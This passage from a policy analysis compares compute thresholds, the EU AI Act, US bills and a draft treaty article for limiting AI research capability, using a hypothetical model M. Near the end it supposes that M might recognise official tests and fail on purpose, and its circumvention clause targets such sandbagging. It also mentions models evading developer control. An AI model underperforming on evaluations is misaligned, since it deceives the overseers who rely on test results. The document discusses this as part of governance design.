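The best-known law that combines an ability with a number is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU scrambled to adapt the Act to generative models while it was still a draft. Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had extra duties since August 2025. They must evaluate and adversarially test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

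A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is based on ability and is relative to other models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

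When it sends the notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. Since the presumption is about capabilities and the rebuttal is about risks, a developer could accept that its model is among the most capable and still argue that it does not present systemic risks.

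The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the factors for it to consider, including test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of business users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but no sooner than six months after the decision.

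Suppose M took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The Commission would presume that M had high-impact capabilities, and M's developer would have to argue that it did not. If M had taken 8 × 10²⁴, the Commission would have to show that M had those capabilities. It could use the logs of M's long project as evidence, because its criteria include autonomy and tools. The score of 46% would be relevant in both cases but would not decide either.

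This arrangement is a good template for a treaty in that the number settles most cases with little effort and officials can still correct the result. But the Act regulates companies, which can challenge the Commission's mistakes in the EU's courts. The consequences are also milder under the Act. If the Commission wrongly classifies a model, the developer has to do more testing and paperwork, whereas the same mistake under a treaty would ban the model.

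### Why computation is a drifting proxy

Regulators like computation as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. MIRI adds that inspectors can check it from outside by monitoring AI chips, and that it tracks ability reasonably well as long as training methods don't change. But methods rarely stay the same, and MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of what it was. MIRI believes the recent decline has been much faster.

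At that rate, the computation needed for a fixed ability after *t* years is:

needed now = needed at the start / 3ᵗ

Between August 2024 and December 2026, the computation needed for a given ability would have fallen about 13-fold. A model that would have taken 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations when the AI Act entered into force would take about 10²⁵ today. A compute threshold meant to catch a particular ability would therefore have to keep falling.

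The EU's threshold can also drift the other way, because the Act compares each model with the best ones. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 may now be far behind the frontier, yet the presumption still covers it. A treaty that forbids a fixed ability would mostly face the first kind of drift.

MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², although some models near the frontier had already used four or five times the higher figure. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and calls its choice of limits a gamble. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

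Enforcement would become harder as the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress at the cited rate, the same chips could reach the same level of ability in about 81 days (730 / 9). MIRI's agreement would also restrict research into better methods, which should slow this progress if states can enforce the restrictions.

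Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations makes the problem look more urgent. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ line alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it put no limits on its own research. The developer would still need a great deal of computation for experiments and synthetic data, which a limit on single training runs doesn't cover.

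backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. One such proposal assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms, because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" of Anthropic's models leaves room for its largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If so, a 10²⁶ line would still catch the models that matter most, for now.

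Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models. Based on McCandlish's figures, that gap seems much too large for most of Anthropic's models, though not necessarily for other companies' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

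Changing the number won't help with abilities that a model gains when it runs. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that American, European, British and Chinese rules were largely based on the assumption that more capable AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. M's long project cost $400,000, and none of that spending would appear in a count of the operations used to train M.

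Computation is therefore a poor basis for presuming that a model can do research, but it is useful for deciding which models the inspectorate must test. A threshold that is too low leads to some unnecessary tests, while one that is too high means the treaty needs another way to cover suspicious models below it, as the EU has with designation.

### The proposals in the US Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would give officials more discretion. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations.

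FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was above $50 million. A revenue threshold is a sensible way to exempt small companies, but a treaty couldn't use one because a government laboratory may have no revenue.

Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), in a July text that Trahan has since revised, also defined the risks that count. The definition included a model evading the control of its developer or user, but excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". M's home state would welcome a similar clause in a treaty, since it could then argue that the costly tools, rather than M, had materially contributed to the harm.

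Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It relies on independent organisations for testing, as FRONTIER does.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because the best models are often unreleased. On Anthropic's capability index, its strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the model most likely to be speeding up the company's research.

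The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. This provision comes closest to a capability limit, but the text quoted by Hashim and colleagues lets CAISI choose the measure. The threshold would then be in an official's order, which CAISI could change as tests stopped being useful. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes". Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would do so almost immediately.

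Congress can delegate this much because American companies are already subject to its laws. Governments would be much more reluctant to let an international official decide what their companies may build.

### Who may change the tests

A test suite annexed to the treaty needs new tasks when the old ones leak or models learn to beat them. Adding the Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules took 600 days, which would be too slow for AI. Other instruments use different procedures for updates.

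| Instrument | Who decides | Time before the change applies | Can one state opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, computation line | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects | Three months for objections, which they can extend by three more | No |
| If Anyone Builds It's draft, computation limits | The Director-General, then a majority of the Executive Council | None in an emergency; the council must approve within 30 days | No |
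| Montreal Protocol, cuts in listed ozone-depleting chemicals | Two thirds of the parties voting, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Six months after notification | No |
| Whaling convention, catch limits | Three quarters of the members voting | 90 days, or longer if a member objects | Yes |

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It allows the fastest changes to its limits. The head of its inspectorate could change the computation limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The council would then seek consensus for 24 hours before voting. The council has 15 members and a quorum of ten, so six governments could change a limit that binds every party if only ten attended. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto.

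States would object to being bound by tests they had never accepted. The United States might sign a treaty with one set of tasks and find two years later that six other governments had chosen a new set on which its models did worse. States would accept the procedure for changing the tasks when they signed, as members of the Montreal Protocol accepted its procedure. But those members knew which chemicals a vote could restrict further, because adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state may decline to ratify. States could not know in the same way what a future version of Suite S would forbid.

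Letting states opt out would meet the objection but could ruin the treaty. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, so it isn't bound by the ban and still hunts whales. The ban has survived because other countries stopped whaling anyway. If China could reject a new test suite and keep building models, the United States would have little reason to accept the suite.

The objection is strongest under Article A, where changing the tasks changes what the treaty forbids. If the treaty instead limits the ability itself, and a score only shifts the burden of proof, changing the tasks has a smaller effect. It still matters when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, because the side that bears the burden then loses.

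Drafters could also match the procedure to the size of the change. The inspectorate could replace leaked tasks on its own if it showed that the new version was equally hard. It would run both versions on a group of reference models, and if those near the limit averaged 48% on the old version and 42% on the new one, it would lower the limit by about six points. A real change to the limit would need a council vote, and a change to the ability itself would need an amendment. If a new version put an existing model over the limit, the developer would have to stop using the model, but its government wouldn't face sanctions for having allowed it earlier.

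### A combined article

A short article could use a presumption for high scores, protection for low ones and direct observation for those in between:

> **Article C.**
>
> 1. No Party shall develop or deploy, or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to develop or deploy, any model that can complete at least one in five AI research projects under the conditions in Annex 1.
>
> 2. The inspectorate shall test, on the suite in Annex 2, every model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and any other model that a Party has good reason to suspect.
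>
> 3. If a model scores 50% or more, the expert body shall presume that it has the ability described in paragraph 1 unless its home state shows that it probably does not.
>
> 4. If a model scores below 40%, the expert body shall clear it, unless a Party shows that the model does markedly worse in official tests than on comparable work, whatever the cause.
>
> 5. In all other cases, the expert body shall give the model 20 projects under the conditions in Annex 1. It shall then decide within 60 days, on all the evidence, whether the model probably has the ability. Nobody may deploy the model or train it further until the expert body decides.
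>
> 6. If a home state withholds a model or its records, the expert body shall presume that the model has the ability.

Annex 1 repeats the conditions of the completed Article B, including tools on general sale and $50,000 for each project. To choose the projects, each state proposes 20 and strikes out ten of the other's.

Paragraph 4 contains the circumvention clause. The words "whatever the cause" follow the EU court's approach to defeat devices, so an accuser doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the model to do badly. Showing circumvention removes the protection and sends the case to the 20 projects, but doesn't by itself make a model illegal. This limited effect makes the broad wording easier for developers to accept.

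### Model M under Article C

Suppose M's official score is 46%. That is too low for the presumption and too high for the protection, so the expert body runs the 20 projects, at a total cost of up to $1 million, and M completes five of them.

That is a quarter of the projects, but the result could be partly luck. If the body began by treating every success rate as equally likely, five successes would give about a 77% chance that M's true rate is at least one in five. Four would give 59% and three 37%. The body therefore finds M over the limit, unless other evidence is strong enough to change this finding. The $400,000 project counts slightly against M, and the 20 failures at $10,000 count slightly in its favour, but neither was at the right budget.

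| | Completed Article A | Completed Article B | Article C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score of 46% | Decides the case | Is one piece of evidence | Sends the case to the 20 projects |
| Second laboratory's higher score | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| Logs of the $400,000 project | Don't count | Count, but the budget was too high | Count, but the budget was too high |
| New projects at $50,000 | Not available | The body may run them, but the states will dispute the choice | The body must run 20, chosen by a fixed method |
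| Result | M is allowed | Undecided on the existing evidence | M is forbidden |

A panel applying Article B could run the same 20 projects and reach the same result. Article C adds a duty to run them, a way to choose them and a deadline. It also lets the inspectorate skip the projects for models with very low scores, which would probably be most of the models it tested.

The exact limit also matters less than it does under Article A. If M had scored 51%, its home state could have asked for the same 20 projects to rebut the presumption. Five successes would have left the presumption in place and three would probably have rebutted it, so a few points on Suite S wouldn't have changed the outcome. The score would have decided the case only if the other evidence was balanced. At the lower line, scoring 41% instead of 39% leads to an investigation instead of clearance, which is much less serious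 than a ban.

Article C still has a gap for models that score below 40%. A model that was good at research but bad at tasks like those in Suite S might get a genuine score of 35%, do no better on similar tasks elsewhere, and keep its protection even if somebody had logs of its research. Drafters could let the head of the inspectorate suspend paragraph 4 for 30 days, as If Anyone Builds It's draft allows for computation limits, while the council considered a new suite. They could also drop the protection, but then an accuser could demand 20 projects for almost any model.

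The 20 projects also have weaknesses. M might recognise them as a test and fail on purpose, though long projects on new questions should look more like a customer's work than the tasks in Suite S do. The two governments' experts may still disagree about whether M's results are real research. Paragraph 5 gives them 60 days, during which even a model that isn't dangerous couldn't be used.
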